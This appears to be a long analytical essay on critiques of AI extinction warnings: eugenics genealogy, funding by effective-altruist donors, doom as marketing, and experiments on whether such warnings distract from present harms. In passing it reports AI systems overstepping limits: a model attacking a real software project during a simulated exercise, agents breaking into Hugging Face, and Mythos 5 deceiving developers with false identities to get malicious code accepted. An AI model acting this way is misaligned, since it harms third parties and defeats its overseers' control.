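Gebru and Torres's most serious charge, stated in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, is that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. Jaiswal reports that they distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton and lasted into the 1970s. Its followers tried to change the population over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the possibility of improving people within a single generation. Second-wave thinkers say they have nothing to do with the prejudices of the first, but Gebru and Torres doubt this.

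Transhumanism links the two waves. Huxley, the biologist who popularised the term, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. The other six ideologies either grew out of transhumanism or share many of its followers. On this account, AGI is the next step in the same project, because its builders hope to create a being superior to any human.

Gebru and Torres also argue that old attitudes have survived along with old ideas. They point to the movements' preoccupation with IQ and to some members' support for Charles Murray, whose writing on race and intelligence many scholars regard as racist. Critics also often cite a racist email that Bostrom sent to a mailing list in the 1990s and apologised for in 2023. They often cite his 2002 paper on existential risk too, which listed "dysgenic pressures", meaning the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children and so lower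 a population's intelligence. Bostrom added that natural selection works too slowly for this to matter before other developments make it irrelevant.

The documents are real, and they are good evidence about the culture in which these ideas grew. Someone deciding whether to join a movement, fund it or let it shape public policy could reasonably care about them. But they are not evidence about whether a misaligned superintelligence would kill people. Galton also discovered statistical correlation, and his successors Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, both eugenicists, developed methods that medical researchers use every day. Their eugenics does not invalidate the drug trials that rely on those methods. An idea's bad origins are a reason to check it for inherited mistakes, and one candidate here is the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity. But that assumption can be criticized without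 reference to its origins, as Pinker does in an argument that never mentions eugenics and is no weaker for leaving it out.

One of the paper's arguments would hold even if its genealogy were wrong. Engineers can test whether a bridge carries the load it was designed for, but a system sold for every purpose has no such specification, so nobody can say which tests it needs to pass. Gebru and Torres call these systems "unscoped" and therefore inherently unsafe, and they want researchers to build well-defined tools instead. This argument should appeal to doomers. UK AISI's testers saw a similar problem in July 2026, when a model they had asked to attack a simulated network targeted a real software project.

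The science journalist Adam Becker spends less time on ancestry. His book *More Everything Forever* (2025) argues that Silicon Valley's visions of superintelligence, immortality and space settlement are mostly bad science, and that billionaires like them because they turn every problem into a technical one and make the pursuit of profit look like an effort to save humanity. He points out that Mars is a worse place to live than Earth was just after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Such objections can seriously weaken longtermism because they challenge its premises. Without space settlement or digital minds, Greaves and MacAskill's figures support only the spending on AI. The doomers' prediction, however, does not depend on space.

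### The oppressed and the Global South

Some critics say longtermists care about trillions of imaginary people at the expense of poor and powerless people who exist. In the blog post *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and three other bioethicists argue that effective altruism's stress on impartial calculation conflicts with movements for social justice, which start from the point of view of the oppressed. They want ethics to address global inequalities of wealth and power. They also find effective altruists too comfortable with existing institutions, citing the philosopher Peter Singer's praise of Bill Gates and Warren Buffett as the greatest effective altruists in history.

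Torres has often quoted a passage that makes the charge more concrete, from the 2013 doctoral thesis of the philosopher Nick Beckstead, an early longtermist. Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. His reason was that people in rich countries innovate and produce more, so saving them has larger effects on the distant future. The qualification matters, because saving a life in a poor country costs far less. Even so, the passage shows that valuing people mainly for their influence on the far future can lead to giving less weight to those who have less of it.

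Effective altruists can answer by pointing to where their money goes. GiveWell, a charity evaluator at the centre of the movement, approved $418 million across 131 grants in its 2025 grant year, largely for health programmes in poor countries. Few of the movement's critics have moved comparable sums to people in extreme poverty. Brennan explains in Asterisk that large effective altruist funders deliberately spread their money over several causes, taking the easiest opportunities in each rather than exhausting one cause. The largest of these funders, Coefficient Giving, has also begun to connect its concerns about AI and global poverty. ASU's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (2026) announces a programme of $10 million to $30 million on how advanced AI will affect human health and welfare, especially in low- and middle-income countries.

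Given these sums, the claim that the movement ignores the poor is false. The complaint about power still stands, because a donor in San Francisco still decides what a village in Malawi needs. Jecker and her colleagues want people harmed by AI to help set the priorities, and a larger health budget would not give those people a say.

The charge also looks different to anyone who thinks the danger is real. More than four in five people live in low- and middle-income countries, so if a company in California built something that killed everyone, most of the dead would be people in those countries who had no vote on the project and little share in its profits. One can therefore object on behalf of the Global South to the race for superintelligence, as well as to the longtermists who warn against it. Brennan argues that Torres and the longtermists mainly disagree about facts. Someone who expects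 AI to cause extinction within thirty years will put AI ahead of climate change, whatever they think about people not yet born.

### Who pays for AI risk work

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these totals:

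| Year | AI safety, security and building up the field | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far |

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI work in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. In 2025 it directed a little over $1 billion to all causes together, so AI received about a third, which was less than GiveWell approved for its own programmes. In 2026 AI will receive about as much as all causes together did in 2025, so the portfolio defence is harder to make than it was a year ago. The range of donors has widened a little, since Coefficient Giving says that more than $200 million of its 2025 total came from people other than its main funder.

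Jaiswal's summary mentions a much larger figure: the tens of billions of dollars that Musk, Moskovitz, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and other rich men have supposedly contributed to the TESCREAL ideologies. Grants for AI safety total far less, so most of that money must be something else, such as investments in companies. Combining grants and investments in one total hides the fact that investors expect a return, unlike donors to alignment research.

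Still, donors and companies have been close from the start. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, then headed by Holden Karnofsky, gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. 虎嗅网's *起底Anthropic前史* (2026), a hostile Chinese account of Anthropic's origins, traces Karnofsky's friendship with Dario Amodei to 2008, when Amodei was a doctoral student who read GiveWell's blog. Around 2016 they shared a house in San Francisco. Amodei advised Karnofsky's foundation on science, and Karnofsky married Amodei's sister Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic. In 2021 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long paid for Yudkowsky's work, led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million. Moskovitz also took part.

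The ties are about to become much more valuable because Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organisations in the world. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects that many of the new millionaires are effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement. Some of this wealth will probably go to politics too. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, found that safety donors were already spending heavily before the midterm elections.

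*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) gives an example of the problem. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a non-profit funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their share prices.

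That is a serious conflict of interest, but it gives a non-profit whose future income depends on Anthropic's shares a reason to go easy on Anthropic and to avoid saying that Anthropic's products should not exist. Critics who suspect safety researchers of exaggerating the danger need a different argument. The most plausible one is that a foundation that pays people to study AI catastrophe will get a large literature on it. Even if every paper is honest, a reader who judges the danger by the number of papers will overestimate it. Readers should correct for this. But the foundations' funding is small beside the hundreds of billions that investors have put into AI itself, which also pay for opinions.

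### Doom as a sales pitch

The charge that extinction warnings are advertising is at least as old as the pause letter, and it became prominent again in September 2026. Within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Altman, Amodei and Musk had all said that AI development should slow down. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) asked why three billionaires would announce that their own products might be too dangerous. She suspected more hype to attract investors, and noted that the warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Two days later, the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx (2026) argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI win press coverage and impress investors, while the greater threat is the damage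 the companies do to the environment.

In Jacobin, Richard Seymour calls this "criti-hype", a word the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that draws on hype and adds to it. For example, a book that attacks social media companies for controlling our minds repeats the companies' own boast to advertisers. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna apply the same idea to the whole AI debate in *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that "AI" is largely a marketing term, that chatbots are machines for extruding synthetic text, and that doomers and boosters both help the industry by treating its products as enormously powerful minds.

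The better versions of the argument accept that the people giving the warnings are sincere. Seymour thinks Coxon and Evan Hubinger believe what they say, but that their belief is useful to their employer because it justifies building a dangerous technology before someone less scrupulous does. That justification was part of the reason for founding OpenAI in 2015. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, agrees that a warning can be both sincere and good for business, since a technology that could end civilisation also sounds capable of handling work emails.

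There is some truth in this, especially Seymour's point about the excuse it gives companies. But it fits the evidence poorly as an account of how AI is sold. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, examined more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promoted efficiency and personal empowerment. If fear of extinction sold subscriptions, companies would presumably have used it in commercials by now. Instead, their advertisements show AI organising a book club or helping a child write a fan letter.

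Investors' behaviour is harder to interpret. Lennard mentions that AI stocks fell in the days after the warnings, yet Anthropic's listing two months later was a record. Shultz notes that the company's prospectus warned that AI might end the world, but American law requires companies to disclose serious risks to investors, so the warning is weak evidence of a marketing plan. Nobody has measured whether talk of extinction raises or lowers the value of an AI company.

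An executive who predicts disaster may also welcome rules that his smaller rivals cannot afford. That can't be the motive of Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to make the product illegal. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before his equity vested. Goertzel thinks an organised network was behind the publicity around the resignation, but that the fear itself is sincere. Serazio can reply that such people help to sell AI whether they mean to or not. But then no statement about AI could count against the claim that it is advertising, because reassurance would make the product sound safe and alarm would make it sound powerful.

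Even if an executive would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning would only be worthless as evidence. A listener who put the risk at 10% before hearing it would have no reason to raise or lower that estimate. Critics who want to show that the risk is unreal need an argument about AI itself.

Seymour argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does, and that doomers slip from describing patterns in its output to treating those patterns as inner causes. But a machine can do damage without an inner life. When Mythos 5 invented false identities to get its malicious code accepted, the developer dealing with it had the same problem whether or not the model had goals of its own.

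### A small world

In Prospect, Philip Ball complains that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims had come from, and assumed that people who make the technology must know best. He quotes Bender's dismay at how the news was constructing expertise. He is surely right to object, given how poor AI researchers' own long-range forecasts have been. Ball also says the real answer to the doomers is to challenge their framing, not to argue about probabilities. That may be good advice for an editor, but a government deciding whether to restrict superintelligence has to judge how dangerous it is.

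Josh Marshall, the founder of the political news site Talking Points Memo, came to the subject as an outsider. In his article for the site, *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, he describes his growing unease at how many of the warnings come from the overlapping worlds of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism. Coxon, for instance, had spent his formative years among rationalists in London. Marshall finds the popular versions of these philosophies absurd, and their prominence among doomers gives him pause. He abbreviates the three movements as ERL, and acknowledges that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine".

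His unease is well founded, because many doomers learned the argument for the danger in the same few places, and warnings that share a source are weaker evidence than independent ones. Suppose someone starts with a 5% estimate of the risk and hears warnings from three experts, each warning twice as likely if the danger is real. If the experts reached their views independently, the odds double three times and the estimate rises to about 30%. If all three learned the argument on the same internet forum, their warnings are closer to one warning than to three, and the estimate should rise only to about 10%.

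Hinton and Bengio matter in this debate partly because neither came up through effective altruism or the rationalists. Both had spent decades building neural networks and were famous long before they spoke publicly about extinction. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers. They are not perfectly independent, since they had certainly met the older arguments by then, and Bengio's non-profit LawZero has since accepted money from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. But both could have dismissed those arguments as silly, as LeCun did, and neither would have wanted to regret his life's work.

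## Do extinction warnings crowd out concern for present harms?

Even a sincere, independent and correct warning can do damage if it draws attention away from problems that are hurting people now. Many AI ethicists think warnings of extinction have this effect, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. A few researchers have run experiments to test it.

### What the critics allege

The best-known statement of the charge that extinction warnings crowd out concern for present harms is Nature's June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors objected that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. They also objected that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation about AI. Price and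 Connelly (2023) replied a few weeks later in *Nature and the Machines*, describing such critics as wanting to push the question of extinction aside, or into the distant future, just as it had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street.

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender listed harms from AI: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They accused corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscience that turns regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. In May 2026, Bender told the BBC that AI companies use fear to distract people from environmental destruction and exploited labour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

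Jecker and colleagues suggest that the story of doom might distract from present harms because it "sells too well". As it spreads, they think, misinformation and lost privacy come to look trivial compared with the end of the world.

The critics make two claims, one about individuals and one about institutions, which need different evidence. The first is that people who hear about extinction will care less about biased algorithms. The second is that extinction risk takes up too much of the limited space, money and time that newspapers, foundations, universities and governments have. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, voters might worry about both dangers while a government committee has time for a hearing on only one.

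### Cause or coincidence?

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the critics' case as a formal argument. They found four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk. For each effect, they asked three questions that must all be answered yes for the critics' argument to hold: does it happen, does the talk cause it, and would it take attention away from present harms?

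| Alleged effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily. Money can support work on both kinds of risk |
| Executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Partly. Academics, politicians and charities also take part | Probably not. Tobacco and energy executives did the same while playing risks down | It could, but fear of catastrophe also strengthens the case for regulation |
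| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Limited evidence | Doubtful. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of stopping staff from reporting risks | Somewhat, if companies also play down present harms |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Recent examples suggest not | Doubtful. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

Causation is hardest to establish for the link that Nature's editorial draws between extinction warnings and investment in AI. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the pause letter and the *Statement on AI Risk* followed in the spring of 2023. ChatGPT probably excited investors and frightened researchers, so investment and fear would have risen together even if neither affected the other.

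Other parts of the analysis have held up less well. Swoboda and colleagues cite Google's chief executive as evidence that companies attend to present harms, because in 2024 he called biased pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable" and withdrew the feature. But the claim that there is little sign of companies talking about future dangers is hard to maintain after Altman, Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown in September 2026, though it remains unclear whether their talk displaced any other concerns. Risto Uuk's job at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, is also relevant.

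A lack of evidence for an argument doesn't make its conclusion false, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that talk of extinction could cause some distraction, because the remedies for present harms and extinction risk can differ. Removing prejudice from training data helps people who face discrimination today, but it may do nothing to stop a misaligned superintelligence. A regulator with a small staff might have to choose which problem to work on.

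### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about individuals. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose one to fit the data.

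Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's present dangers, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone or political slant wouldn't affect the answers.

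Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits on up to three measures:

- **Capability:** how likely AI is to cause the problem or be capable of causing it.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

In the February experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked only about capability. They then realised that this question might mix up how likely a problem is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked about likelihood and impact separately. In June they used all three measures.

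The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. A negative number for present harms would be a sign of distraction.

| What people rated | Scale | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1–5 | February | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.31 | 0.25 |
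| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | February | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. If none of them were true, about three would pass that test by luck, so the adjusted figures set a stricter standard.

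The headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for present harms also went up, including the only one that clearly differs from zero after adjustment. People who had just read about extinction seem, if anything, to have become slightly more worried about AI in general.

### The result that points the other way

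The May experiment is the exception. Its extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, with an adjusted P of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. This is the effect that Jecker and her colleagues describe, in which the prospect of extinction makes ordinary harms seem smaller. Taken alone, the experiment would be respectable evidence for the critics.

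The same participants also rated present harms as more likely. Suppose someone would otherwise have rated a present harm 7 out of 10 for both likelihood and impact. Multiplying the two ratings gives 49 as a crude measure of concern. With the average changes in May, likelihood would rise to 7.36 and impact would fall to 6.58, giving 48.4, which is almost the same.

The June experiment then failed to reproduce the drop. Its result for impact was a rise of 0.11 points, and the reported P implies a standard error of about 0.15. The 95% range is therefore roughly

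0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or −0.18 to +0.40.

A fall of 0.42 is well outside this range, but a fall of 0.1 is not. The simple average of the May and June results is about −0.15, so a small loss of concern is still possible. The June experiment had no British participants, so it couldn't show whether the drop in May came mainly from them.

The impact scores are also weak evidence in either direction, because people probably give any serious problem a high score, which makes it hard to tell how much worse they think one disaster is than another. Participants rated the impact of existential catastrophe about as highly as that of present harms. Taken literally, those ratings would mean that human extinction matters no more than misinformation or biased decisions.

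### What a rating cannot capture

Hoes and Gilardi have the best evidence on whether extinction warnings make individuals less concerned about present harms, and it counts against the critics. But each participant read five headlines once and answered immediately. Someone who has followed arguments about doom for three years might grow bored or come to see everything else as trivial. Paid participants on a website may also read more carefully than people scrolling through the news.

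Ratings also let participants avoid choosing between risks. A participant can give extinction and job losses 9 out of 10 each, whereas a voter or donor often has to favour one. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank problems and to support a petition, but their published test of whether extinction warnings distract from present harms relies on the separate ratings.

The comparison with a group that read nothing cannot show whether one story displaces another. On a real front page, a story about extinction may take the place of one about wrongful arrests. Readers would then know less about wrongful arrests, even if the extinction story had no effect on their feelings. An editor's decision would cause this loss, so it falls under the claim about institutions.

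The experiments haven't ended the argument, but at least one prominent critic has changed his mind. Techdirt quoted a 2023 comment on the pause letter in which Arvind Narayanan wrote that companies had repeatedly used such warnings to divert attention from present harms. When Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared, he praised it and said he had been wrong about distraction. His view had changed more than a year earlier, partly because he had seen people concerned with safety and people concerned with ethics benefit from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

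### Searches and news stories

No one has run an experiment on institutions, because researchers can't randomly assign newspapers to ignore extinction warnings. They have to look at where attention and money went and guess where they would have gone otherwise.

Google searches are a rough measure of public curiosity. Swoboda and colleagues point out that interest in AI ethics and related harms grew or held steady after extinction became news in 2023. When searches about existential risk rose, searches for Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, tended to rise too, while searches for "copyright" and "AI ethics" tended to fall slightly. Events such as a new model launch can affect all of these searches at once, so the correlations are weak evidence about causes.

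Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the *Statement on AI Risk* and the British government's AI safety summit in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. If these figures are a fair guide to public interest, a present harm made people curious about regulation after years of extinction warnings had failed to.

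News coverage shows a similar pattern. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find 16,312 articles that described harms or risks from AI and to sort them into one or more categories.

| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
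|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual images made without consent | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

These figures limit how much coverage extinction could have displaced. If every article about existential risk had replaced one about a present harm, and none had mentioned any other problem, the number of articles on other harms would have been at most about 8% higher without them. There is a stronger case that environmental damage was neglected, but extinction coverage is unlikely to be the reason, because half the articles were about other subjects, mainly jobs and politics.

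The ceiling applies only to the number of articles, and one extinction story at the top of a front page may reach more people than twenty short reports on privacy. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they sought, largely because of paywalls, so their sample misses much of what subscribers read. The sample also ends two years before the warnings of September 2026, when the balance may have been different.

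Coverage also varied with political slant. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets, and environmental harm in 0.7%, compared with 2.4%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that American outlets on the right wrote most about criminals and other malicious users, while those on the left wrote most about social, economic and environmental damage. Some of the apparent competition between risks may therefore reflect political differences between outlets.

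### Money

Critics have a stronger case on funding, at least at first sight. Coefficient Giving is on track to spend over $1 billion on AI safety and related work in 2026. The largest recent commitment on the other side is Humanity AI, which ten American foundations announced in October 2025. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a five-year programme covering subjects such as work, education, democracy and the arts. Its average spending would be $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone is on track to spend in 2026.

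The funding gap shows that one cause has richer donors, but not that it took money from the other. The Ford, MacArthur and Mellon foundations funded work on social justice and culture long before they heard warnings about superintelligence, and their support for AI ethics has grown since. The Ford Foundation gave Timnit Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, three months after the *Statement on AI Risk*. The second grant raised the foundation's support from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year.

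The effect also depends on what donors to AI safety would otherwise have supported. Coefficient Giving's main donors also fund health programmes in poor countries, so if fear of extinction displaced any of their other giving, it was more likely malaria nets than research on facial recognition. That would still be a real loss, but a different one from the loss the ethicists describe.

### Conference papers

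AI ethicists can see the change most directly in their own profession. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. In 2020, 34 of the papers were about AI safety and 318 about AI ethics. By 2025, safety had overtaken ethics, with 1,282 papers to 1,213.

Silva treats this as a serious loss of focus. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva acknowledges that some of this gap follows from her definitions, because she counted most work on social bias as ethics. But measures that don't depend on the labels show the same pattern. For example, several papers found that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English. These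 filters are safety tools, yet the researchers presented their work as ethics.

This is good evidence that safety researchers ignore a kind of harm they could be studying, but much weaker evidence that they have crowded out the people who do study it. Ethics papers nearly quadrupled in five years, and their share of all papers rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. Papers that focus on race went from 17 to 69. The best evidence of crowding out comes from the big technical conferences, where ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025 while safety reached 6.4%. Even there, nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been if safety research had stayed small.

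Growth in safety research is also not the same as growth in doomerism. About 72% of the safety papers are about understanding what happens inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, deal mainly with biological weapons, tests for dangerous abilities, deception by AI systems or ways of controlling AI that might resist. Much of the other work is relevant to extinction, as doomers would say, but companies also pay for much of the same research to stop their chatbots from insulting customers.

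Safety and ethics researchers may lose more by ignoring each other than by competing. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, and the links between the fields depended on a few people. A safety researcher who never meets anyone studying deployed systems is unlikely to learn that a filter is silencing Black users. This separation could leave present harms neglected even if money and attention for both fields kept growing.

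### An evening at Harvard

The headline experiments measured the effect of a few minutes' reading. Longer exposure to the argument can shift people's views further, judging by a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case he and Yudkowsky make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

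*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 of the roughly 180 attendees, who completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The respondents' median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

That 20-point jump in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median moves a whole range when a few people near the middle change their answer. The mean rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer both times, while 29 went up and 6 went down.

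Newcomers moved the most.

| Familiarity with the argument | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern would appear if people were responding to arguments, since those who had already heard them had less to learn. It would also appear if newcomers were easier to impress. The experts' decline comes from two people and may be due to chance.

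The study had no control group, so some of the rise could come from answering the same question twice in a room full of worried people. Participants may also have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just applauded, even though their answers were anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been more likely to leave early. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study, so the speaker helped measure his own success in persuading the audience. The second survey came immediately after the event, so it couldn't measure whether the rise lasted.

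The survey didn't ask about bias, jobs or misinformation, so it doesn't directly show whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms. Researchers could test this fairly by holding a similar event, asking the audience about present harms as well, and surveying them again after six months alongside people who had attended a talk on another subject.

### Jobs and children before extinction

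Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, wanted to know which warnings about AI would move the general public to act. That is harder than persuading an audience that came to hear about extinction. The researchers accept that AI could cause human extinction and want stronger policies to prevent it, so they had no motive to make extinction warnings look weak.

In October 2025 researchers tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find out what would make people take actions such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling.

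Of the six themes, jobs came first, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological explanations for this. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and they respond best to things they can connect with their own lives. The message test supports the last explanation better than the others. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, but they did better than messages about extinction. The Harvard audience and Hoes and Gilardi's participants became more worried when they heard about extinction, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people automatically avoid such thoughts.

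The method ranks messages only against each other. People must keep choosing a best and a worst, so one theme has to finish last even if they find all six convincing. The test therefore shows that extinction motivates people less than job losses do, but not that it fails to motivate anyone. Participants also only had to say what they found compelling, which is easier than writing to a member of Congress. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but seldom saw job losses as a reason for political action, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

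Even so, these results count against the simplest form of the distraction hypothesis. If ordinary people find extinction the least compelling of six reasons to worry about AI, it is unlikely to be displacing their concern about jobs and children. Officials, donors and editors could still respond differently, because they hear more from experts and lobbyists than the public does.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people who fear extinction should campaign on AI's harms to jobs and children instead. They hope that public anger about these harms will create demand for laws that also reduce the risk of extinction. Concern about present harms would then help the doomers' cause rather than being crowded out by it. But this works only if the same laws address both present harms and extinction. Age limits for companion chatbots, for example, might satisfy worried parents but would do nothing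 to slow the development of superintelligence.

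## Opinion polls and the warnings of September 2026

Trippenbach and colleagues advised campaigners to talk about jobs and children. Less than a year later, a warning about extinction drew a very large audience. Within a month of that warning, three national polls had asked Americans about the dangers of AI. The answers give some idea of how much of the doomers' case the public accepts.

### Seven posts on X

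Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, most of them at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. In seven posts on X he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

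He had a different complaint about each company. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff understood the danger, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought the safety work at both companies was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also objected to private firms making such a decision alone, and suggested the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

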